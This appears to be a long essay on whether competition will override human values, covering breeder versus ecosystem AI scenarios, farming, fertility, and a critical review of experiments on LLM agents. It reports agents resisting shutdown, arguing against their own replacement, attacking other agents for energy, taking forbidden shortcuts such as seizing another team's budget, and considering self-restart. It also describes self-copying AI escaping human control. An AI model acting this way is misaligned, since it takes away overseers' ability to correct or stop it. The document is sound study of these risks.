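In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without that control. They think AI could soon move towards ecosystem scenarios. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers several of their objections. One is that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but breeding AI for intelligence might. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player and are no harder to switch off. That is true, but a chess computer never has to deal with people or make plans that depend on staying switched on.

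Another objection, from Müller and colleagues, is that when anyone can download a model and thousands of users copy and change it, the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who took them in many different directions. I think he is right as long as a person chooses each copy, but not if a program can rent a server, install itself there and pay the bill without anyone's approval. The fraction of running copies that no person decided to start would therefore be a better measure of wildness than the number of people who can download a model.

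It also matters where an AI system's money comes from. If its computing time is paid for by customers who can judge its work and go elsewhere, it is in the favourable case of Lo and Zhao's model, where reward covers the cost of helping. If it earns money by trading shares, it can afford the same number of copies whether or not it has helped anyone. Advertising income falls in between, because it rewards holding people's attention, which a system can do without benefiting them.

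Companies could also record how much of the recovery work after each serious AI outage needed human engineers, and whether those engineers gave priority to systems with a good record or restarted everything. If they restart everything, being helpful doesn't improve a system's chance of being restored, however much it depends on people. Independent testers could estimate buyers' accuracy by checking how often buyers mistake a system that only seems helpful for one that is.

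For now, people decide which major models to train and release, customers pay for much of their use, and engineers repair them, so the comparison with domestic animals fits better. It may not fit every system for long. Boudry thinks that some self-copying AI will probably escape eventually, through an accident or malice, and that attempts to destroy it would favour the copies that are hardest to eliminate, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails, so an escaped AI might keep much of the character that people bred into it.

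Both pictures could then be true of different systems. An escaped AI would have to steal or earn all its computing time, while a useful one would get it from people who want it to run. That gives useful systems a large advantage as long as people own most of the computers.

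## Historical cases: when competition overrode what people wanted

Human societies have long competed for land and food, and their history gives some evidence about whether rivals get the future they want. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

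### Farmers and foragers

Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When farmers and foragers fought over land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers. Even if hunger and illness made each farmer half as good a fighter, the farmers would have five times the foragers' strength. They also couldn't easily go back to foraging, because the valley would then feed only a tenth of them.

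Citing work by Patricia Lambert and Clark Spencer Larsen, Assadi says that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it for humanity. Stone Age people had no way to agree across continents to remain foragers.

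Parts of this account are disputable. Assadi relies on genetic evidence from Robert Sokal and colleagues that farming spread through Europe because farmers moved, and he calls displacement "at least a plausible interpretation" of such results. The example would be much weaker if most foragers had willingly taken up farming from their neighbours. Skeletal evidence about health is also hard to interpret. A long illness marks the bones only if the person survives it for a while, so a cemetery full of scarred skeletons may hold tougher people than one full of clean skeletons.

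Scholars also disagree about living standards. Gowdy (2021) describes field studies of the San, the Hadza and other foragers that found plenty of leisure, rich social lives and little inequality, though twentieth-century foragers may differ from Stone Age ones. Many scholars think farming made people more prosperous, while others think it made very poor people even poorer. The example requires both that farmers won because of their numbers and that the average farmer was worse off, and this disagreement makes the second claim less certain than the first.

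If Assadi is right, farmers still valued health and leisure as ends but got less of what they wanted, because a way of life that was better at gathering resources had spread. This could happen without anyone adopting survival and growth as ends. Most of their distant descendants alive today are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly everyone before them, but those gains did not help the farmers who went hungry 8,000 years ago.

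### Costly practices that last

Assadi also gives examples in which competition has not overridden what people wanted. Many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he says nuclear power is generally safer. By relaxing these rules, a country could use more energy without the illness and lost work that pollution causes. He accepts that this example is controversial. He also mentions religions and constitutions that have kept their main features for a very long time, and quotes John Adams's 1787 prediction that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

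The nuclear example shows that countries can tolerate a disadvantage for decades. The other examples are harder to interpret, because a practice that lasts may be a competitive advantage. A constitution that settles who governs next without a civil war helps a country compete, and a religion may last because believers have large families.

Outside pressure can also change practices that people care about deeply. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series on better futures, describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, which had been a defining practice. The US government pressed the church to end it, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain similarly pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade, a change that almost everyone now welcomes.

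In these cases a stronger power got what it deliberately chose, so they are not examples of blind selection. But they do show that people's values can change to match their behaviour. The descendants of people who lost a way of life may not want it back, and may find it hard to see that anything was lost.

### Fewer children

Falling birth rates are a more serious problem for the view that competition always wins, because natural selection acts directly on reproduction. According to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), women averaged 5.3 children worldwide in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and the world as a whole needs slightly more because more children die young in poor countries.

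The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that global fertility is probably now below replacement for the first time. They expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations projected a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Japan's fertility rate fell to a record low of 1.14 in 2025 (Japan Herald), while South Korea's rose slightly to 0.8 (Korea Times). Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* (Pielke, 2025) lists rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, all lower than the American rate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates have lately fallen most in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling.

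These figures seem to show people using their freedom to pursue other values, such as careers, travel or more time with one child. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, has made it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. If parents have fewer children because each child needs years of tutoring to keep up with classmates, competition is partly responsible for small families too, and some of those parents may have wanted more children.

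Birth rates might recover, though the evidence so far is discouraging. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examined 55 countries and territories where the rate had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found no rebound where the number of children women have over their lifetimes had fallen low.

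Small families may do little harm to the people who have them. *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil, 2026) estimates that the effect on American living standards would be small, negative and slow to arrive. But the farming example suggests that small families could still be a competitive disadvantage, because early farmers won through numbers even if each of them lived worse.

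### Hanson's dream time

Hanson expects the present freedom to end. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes the modern era as a brief period in which people are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. He borrows the name from Aboriginal stories about a time that set the laws and values of later generations.

Hanson argues that economic growth must nearly stop, because even income that doubled only once a century would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have many more children than their neighbours. Unless a strong central power prevents it, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy, until most people live near subsistence. Hanson thinks these people will be basically happy, but they will have little to spare for anything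 that doesn't help them survive.

A small group can take over quickly. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group whose women have six children each, all of whom grow up and stay, so the group triples every generation. If everyone else declines by a quarter per generation, the group becomes a majority after five generations, or about 150 years. But if two thirds of the children leave and adopt their neighbours' habits, the group doesn't grow at all. Whether such groups take over therefore depends on how many of their children stay. Over a million years, it might take only one group that keeps enough of its children.

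One of Hanson's readers doubted that everyone would remain free to have as many children as they liked, because whoever was in charge would probably restrict reproduction where it caused problems. Hanson had allowed for strong central control, so they disagree mainly about how likely it is. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written 15 years after the original post, Hanson admitted that he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

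### Why two centuries are a poor guide

Assadi gives two reasons why recent history may make competition look weaker than it is. First, people have wealth to spare only while income grows faster than population, an argument close to Hanson's. Second, technology has been changing too quickly for selection to have much effect.

Suppose a law makes the countries that have it grow 0.1% a year faster than the rest. If those countries begin with 1% of the world's economy, they need about 4,600 years to reach half. If technology stood still, the law would have thousands of years to spread, as farming did, and would become dominant. But if a new technology makes the law useless after 50 years, those countries' share will have risen only to about 1.05%, and an observer would see no sign of selection.

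But a short record is a poor basis for pessimism too. As ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025* (2025) points out, Thomas Malthus wrote at the start of a surge in Britain's population, caused by deaths falling before births did. He treated the surge as a general law, but it has happened only once in each society that has gone through it. Assuming that birth rates will stay low forever may be the same mistake.

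### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, one of which is a world government that could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. The highest level of human organisation has risen from bands to cities to superpowers, but no state has ruled the whole world. A world government might form by agreement, or through conquest if one country's economy grew much faster than the others. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar jump today might take a country from 15% to 95%. The government would also have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life.

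Strong coordination among many parties might work without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for the spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries also limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Such agreements are harder to reach when they change the balance of power. If two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could give it 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting, but the extra land might make it strong enough to take the rest later. Rivals might jointly build machines to enforce the deal, if each could trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a flaw in software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winner's code looked harmless but could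 accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling fakes.

The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Some foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't cross the sea to reach them. The late switch depends on similar protection, since a civilisation can safely stop expanding only when its rivals can no longer take what it holds. The expansion of the universe might provide this protection in tens of billions of years, when it will have completely separated groups of galaxies.

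If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

With a 50% chance at each step, the result is 12.5%. This is a lower bound because a condition may be present and still fail to help. For example, a world government might decide to let competition continue.

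| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defence, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |

The percentages are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He argues that to dismiss the danger, a person needs to be very confident about at least one of the conditions or fairly confident about all of them. The third row shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. If countries fail to form a world government because they don't trust each other, they will probably fail to coordinate in other ways too.

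The calculation has two weak points. It assumes that humanity survives. A 20% chance of extinction would reduce the 12.5% to 10%. It also assumes that only these conditions can help. If people had an even chance of getting a future they had chosen without any of these conditions, the figure would fall to 6.25%.

### A single authority and its dangers

Bostrom's singleton, a single power over the whole world, would meet the first condition. It could give up some output for music or friendship without losing power to a rival.

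Having no rivals would also protect a bad government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state "could economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind". Its subjects would have no other country to copy or flee to. The error-corrected records and tireless AI officials that might preserve good values for millions of years would preserve a tyrant's values too. Assadi therefore urges great caution about promoting a world government and suggests coordination among many parties may be more promising.

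Hanson doubts that a world government would end selection. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that future beings will come to value having descendants directly, which would make them close to pure expanders. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval. He thinks the only way to escape selection is to stop evolution almost completely, and that a civilisation that did so might slowly rot. He doesn't think escaping selection is worth that risk.

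Some people who read drafts of Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* were more hopeful, and thought that even a dictator, given good advice, would work out what makes a future valuable and then pursue it. The essay rejects this. If there are objective moral truths, the dictator may find them alien and have no motivation to act on them. If there are none, different people could reflect carefully and reach very different conclusions.

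People's agreement today is weak evidence against this, because much of it is about means such as health, wealth and freedom. Once people have plenty of these, they will spend more on their final values and, according to the essay, will probably disagree more. Similarly, two people who start together and walk in any direction are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

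It also does not predict that the universal means will bring about most of what is valuable by themselves. Knowledge and great engineering may be good in themselves, and people with almost any goal will produce some of both. But people who want such things only because they are useful will pursue them less than people who love them, just as someone who wants books only for their usefulness will own fewer than someone who loves books.

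### Trade between value systems

The essay presents trade as more promising. If most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group might consider this nearly the best possible result, and the minority would not need to convert anyone or win a war to get it.

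Two groups can also share resources by making something they both value. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, with each owning half of everything. If they work separately, each gets half of what it could have had with all the resources. If they can instead create beings that are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as specialised ones would be, each gets 90%.

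Trade helps groups least when they always want more resources and have very specific ideas about how to use them. An extreme case is a pure expander, which values only expansion. It might accept a society of happy people if they expanded 99% as fast as joyless machines, but not if they expanded half as fast. Human values therefore gain less from such a deal the more a civilisation has to slow its expansion to keep people happy, because it has less to offer the expander.

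Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Even if people rarely carry out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good, because suffering may matter more than happiness or take fewer resources to produce. A majority could also ban something that only a minority values, and if very few people hold power, many values will have no one to bargain for them.

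MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. The essay names an evolutionary future as one thing that could prevent a good outcome even if nearly everyone wanted it. Advanced AI might make contracts that nobody can break, which would help, but the parties would have to sign them while people with human values still own something others want.

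## Experiments: whether AI agents put survival before their task

An AI system can enforce a contract or carry out any other human plan only if it keeps working when the job threatens the system itself. Researchers have begun to test this with agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They put an agent in a simulated world or office, give it a reason to protect itself or gather resources, and count how often it does so at the expense of its task or other agents. The theorems about useful means predict some of this behaviour for ideal agents, but a language model might protect itself for different reasons.

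### Energy, attacks and poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as agents on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stands still, and it dies if it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive.

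In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. One attacker's message read, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami also tested a prompt with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's drop may reflect a genuine survival instinct that the added sentence suppressed. The samples are too small to be strong evidence for this. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks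 to one. If the sentence had no effect, randomly reassigning those twelve trials to the two conditions would still produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Chance is even harder to rule out because this was the biggest change among eight models.

Masumori and Ikegami also gave agents the task of going north to collect treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed a poison zone in the other, where they warned agents in the prompt that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

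| Model | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Half of the models mostly refused to enter the poison, but this may not show that they put survival before the task. The three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 steps on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to enter the poison. In a better test, the agent would be able to deliver the treasure but would die afterwards.

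### Fighting for food and competing for mates

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the pressure to survive. The Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology holds that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a grid for up to 60 turns and used up some food every turn. Pasichnyk ran six games at five rates of food use. Attacks made up between 9.5% and 14.6% of actions and were most frequent at a medium rate, where trade also peaked at 29 exchanges.

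In another game, food was easy to get and agents competed for mates. Half could propose reproduction, and the other half could accept or refuse. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns, and 12 were alive at the end, compared with one to four in the survival games. Pasichnyk concludes that this kind of competition eliminates aggression.

Low food cost alone can't explain why the mating game was peaceful, because two survival games with the same food cost had 76 and 85 attacks. But the mating game also ran on newer software, with a smaller grid and extra actions, and any of these changes might be responsible. Results also vary a lot between games. Two early trial games with the same food cost and number of resource sites had 58 and 10 attacks. To support the conclusion, Pasichnyk would need to repeat the mating game many times on the same software as the survival games.

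Hunger doesn't seem to explain most of the fighting. When food was cheapest, agents could live for more than 30 turns on what they started with, yet attacks still made up nearly 12% of their actions. The survival prompt began by telling each agent that it was in a "survival arena", and that phrase alone may have encouraged fighting.

### Agents that are told what to value

Pasichnyk's agents had no assigned goal, whereas *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared two goals in the same world. Its five small models used energy for all the text they generated, including their reasoning, and regained it by answering exam questions. An agent with no energy stopped until another agent donated some. The prompts told every agent to stay active. In some groups they also told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in others to maximise the total energy of all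 agents. Each version ran five times, with 30 rounds per run.

Agents maximising their own energy never donated in the main experiment. Under the shared goal, one small Gemma model used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. It never ran out under the selfish goal. Most donations went to the two largest models, although these earned back less than half the energy they used. An agent that carefully calculated how to raise the group's total would probably have left them switched off.

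An agent told to maximise its own energy is about as close as these experiments come to a pure expander, so its treatment of others is interesting. In another version, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in all and only under the selfish goal. This is weak evidence of restraint, because ruining a job gains the saboteur no energy, so a perfectly selfish agent would usually have avoided it too. A more informative test would let agents gain energy by harming others.

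*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested the choice between self and group more directly. Groups of five agents shared a fishery and voted on laws they wrote themselves. When the lake could not feed all five, they often proposed expelling members but rarely passed the proposals. Rehm then collected 5,760 votes from eight models on one fixed law that permanently removed a named agent, varying which agent it removed, how scarce the fish were, and which short note the prompt contained.

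Agents given no note accepted their own removal in 4% of votes when fish were plentiful and 34% when the lake couldn't support everyone. Under that severe scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised the figure to 91%, and a note telling agents to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Each percentage is based on about 80 votes, so chance can't explain the difference.

The agents favoured themselves in some circumstances. In a second experiment, Rehm tested a law that would later remove an agent. Naming the future victim cut support for the law by 38.6 percentage points if the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 if it was another agent. But a single sentence could reverse the choice between self and group, so it is hard to conclude that these models give their own survival any consistent weight.

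### Shutdown and replacement

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a test that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

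Clearer instructions reduced this resistance. With an instruction in the prompt to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the prompt added that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, but dropped to 2% when the prompt ranked shutdown above "literally any other instruction". When a team at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, none resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

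Thorstad points out that the evidence is narrow. The test used a single task in which continuing hurt nobody, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this is far from showing that future systems would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models without giving them a task that could be interrupted. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better, and gave each scenario to every model twice. The model played the installed system the first time and the proposed replacement the second, with the same scores both times. It showed bias if it argued for keeping the installed system in the first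 role and for replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 had the highest, 77.7%.

As a control, the models also judged the same decisions from an outsider's position. These verdicts mostly matched the ones they gave as the replacement, so the bias came mainly from models defending their place when they were the installed system. In that role, they tended to invent switching costs that they dismissed when the roles changed.

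A low rate of self-preservation doesn't prove good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test scores and real model names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. A civilisation that gave up control this readily wouldn't cling to power, but it might hand control to a worse successor.

### Rules at work

More recent tests look like ordinary office work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down or keeping a service running on a small budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company rules usually forbade. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

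The models took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs each.

| Change to the task | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Up 15.7 points, from 4 to 37 of 210 runs |
| Shortcut permitted | Up 6.2 points |
| Rules made vague | Up 4.8 points |
| Success described as critical | No change |
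| Existential language added to critical stakes | Down 0.5 points |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Down 7.6 points |

In one blocked task, a model called GLM-5.1 broke the rule against taking other people's resources by moving 500 credits from another team's budget to keep a service running. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle but reported the shortfall and followed the rule, even though that meant leaving the task unfinished.

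OpenAI has also disclosed a case from real use, according to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report. An internal model working as a research assistant learned from staff messages that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but gave up the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this was not misalignment, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. This single case shows that a model can consider restarting itself outside a test, and can drop the idea and ask for help instead, but it doesn't show how often models do this.

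### Three explanations

An agent might reason from its goal to survival, as Omohundro's chess robot does. The office tasks offer the best evidence for this, because the agents' behaviour changed with usefulness even when permission stayed the same, while dramatic language had almost no effect. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records confirmed that an agent took a shortcut for the task, it had tried the official route first. But this is reasoning about one assigned job, and it doesn't show that the models value survival or resources across all their jobs.

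An agent might instead imitate what people write about survival. Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation, since human writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. University of California researchers, who found that models sometimes act to preserve other models, similarly suggest that the models may have copied the human instinct to protect loved ones and strangers (Fortune, 2026). Imitation would explain why attacks were common in an "arena" even when food was easy to get. It fits some of Rehm's results less well, because most human stories treat death as more serious than a breach of procedure. Telling voters that an expelled agent would die reduced support for expelling another agent by only 10 points, whereas requiring a documented violation and a prior warning reduced it by 28.

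The replacement test also suggests, though not decisively, that models are imitating rather than calculating. If models defended their place because they had worked out that survival was useful, more reasoning should strengthen the defence. In one OpenAI model, raising the reasoning setting from low to high cut the bias from 69.8% to 37.9%. However, longer reasoning may make a model more likely to realise that it is being tested, which could itself reduce the bias. One reasoning model's bias fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when the prompt mentioned an evaluation.

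The remaining possibility is that the agent misjudges which instruction takes priority. A model told to finish some maths problems and also to allow a shutdown has to guess. This explains most of the shutdown results, since resistance nearly vanished when the prompt made the priority clear. But clear instructions would also stop resistance from an agent that reasons from its goal, if its main goal is to obey instructions. So the drop in resistance doesn't rule out goal-based reasoning.

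One experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers would check that the agent can correctly state which instruction comes first, then vary whether its survival helps the task. In the version where survival doesn't help, an identical copy would finish the job just as well. The simplest form of each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Ranking unclear, survival helps | Ranking clear, survival helps | Ranking clear, survival doesn't help |
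|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from its task | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Imitates survival stories | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Misreads its priorities | Resists | Complies | Complies |

Another check would be to repeat the test without words such as "die" and "survival" while keeping the incentives the same, which should weaken any imitation of stories. Real models will probably show a mixture of imitation and goal-based reasoning. In the office tasks, agents had usually opened the relevant rules before they broke them, which suggests goal-based reasoning. Yet in a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4, so some of the earlier shortcuts may have come from giving the rules too little weight.

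### From sixty turns to a billion years

None of these experiments measures the quantities in the break-even rule. We can't infer from an attack rate of 50% on a grid how much safer a civilisation would be without human values, or how much of what people value would remain if it dropped them. The agents also had nothing to lose, because energy was a number in a prompt, the victims were other copies of language models, and the poison killed nobody. A person who betrays her friends in a board game may be loyal to them when real money is at stake, and the reverse can happen too.

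The games are also too short to show how agents change over time. An agent that lives for 20 steps builds no successors, and its values have no time to drift, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether a late switch would work. A single game also leaves no time for selection over many generations, so seeing a model share its last energy tells us little about which models people will copy or competition will favour.

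An agent with an excellent record in short tests could still cause trouble over a long period. Zero shortcuts in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. At that rate, an agent that faced 100 similar, independent temptations would have an 87% chance of giving in at least once. Whether that mattered would depend on what the agent took and whether anyone could recover it.
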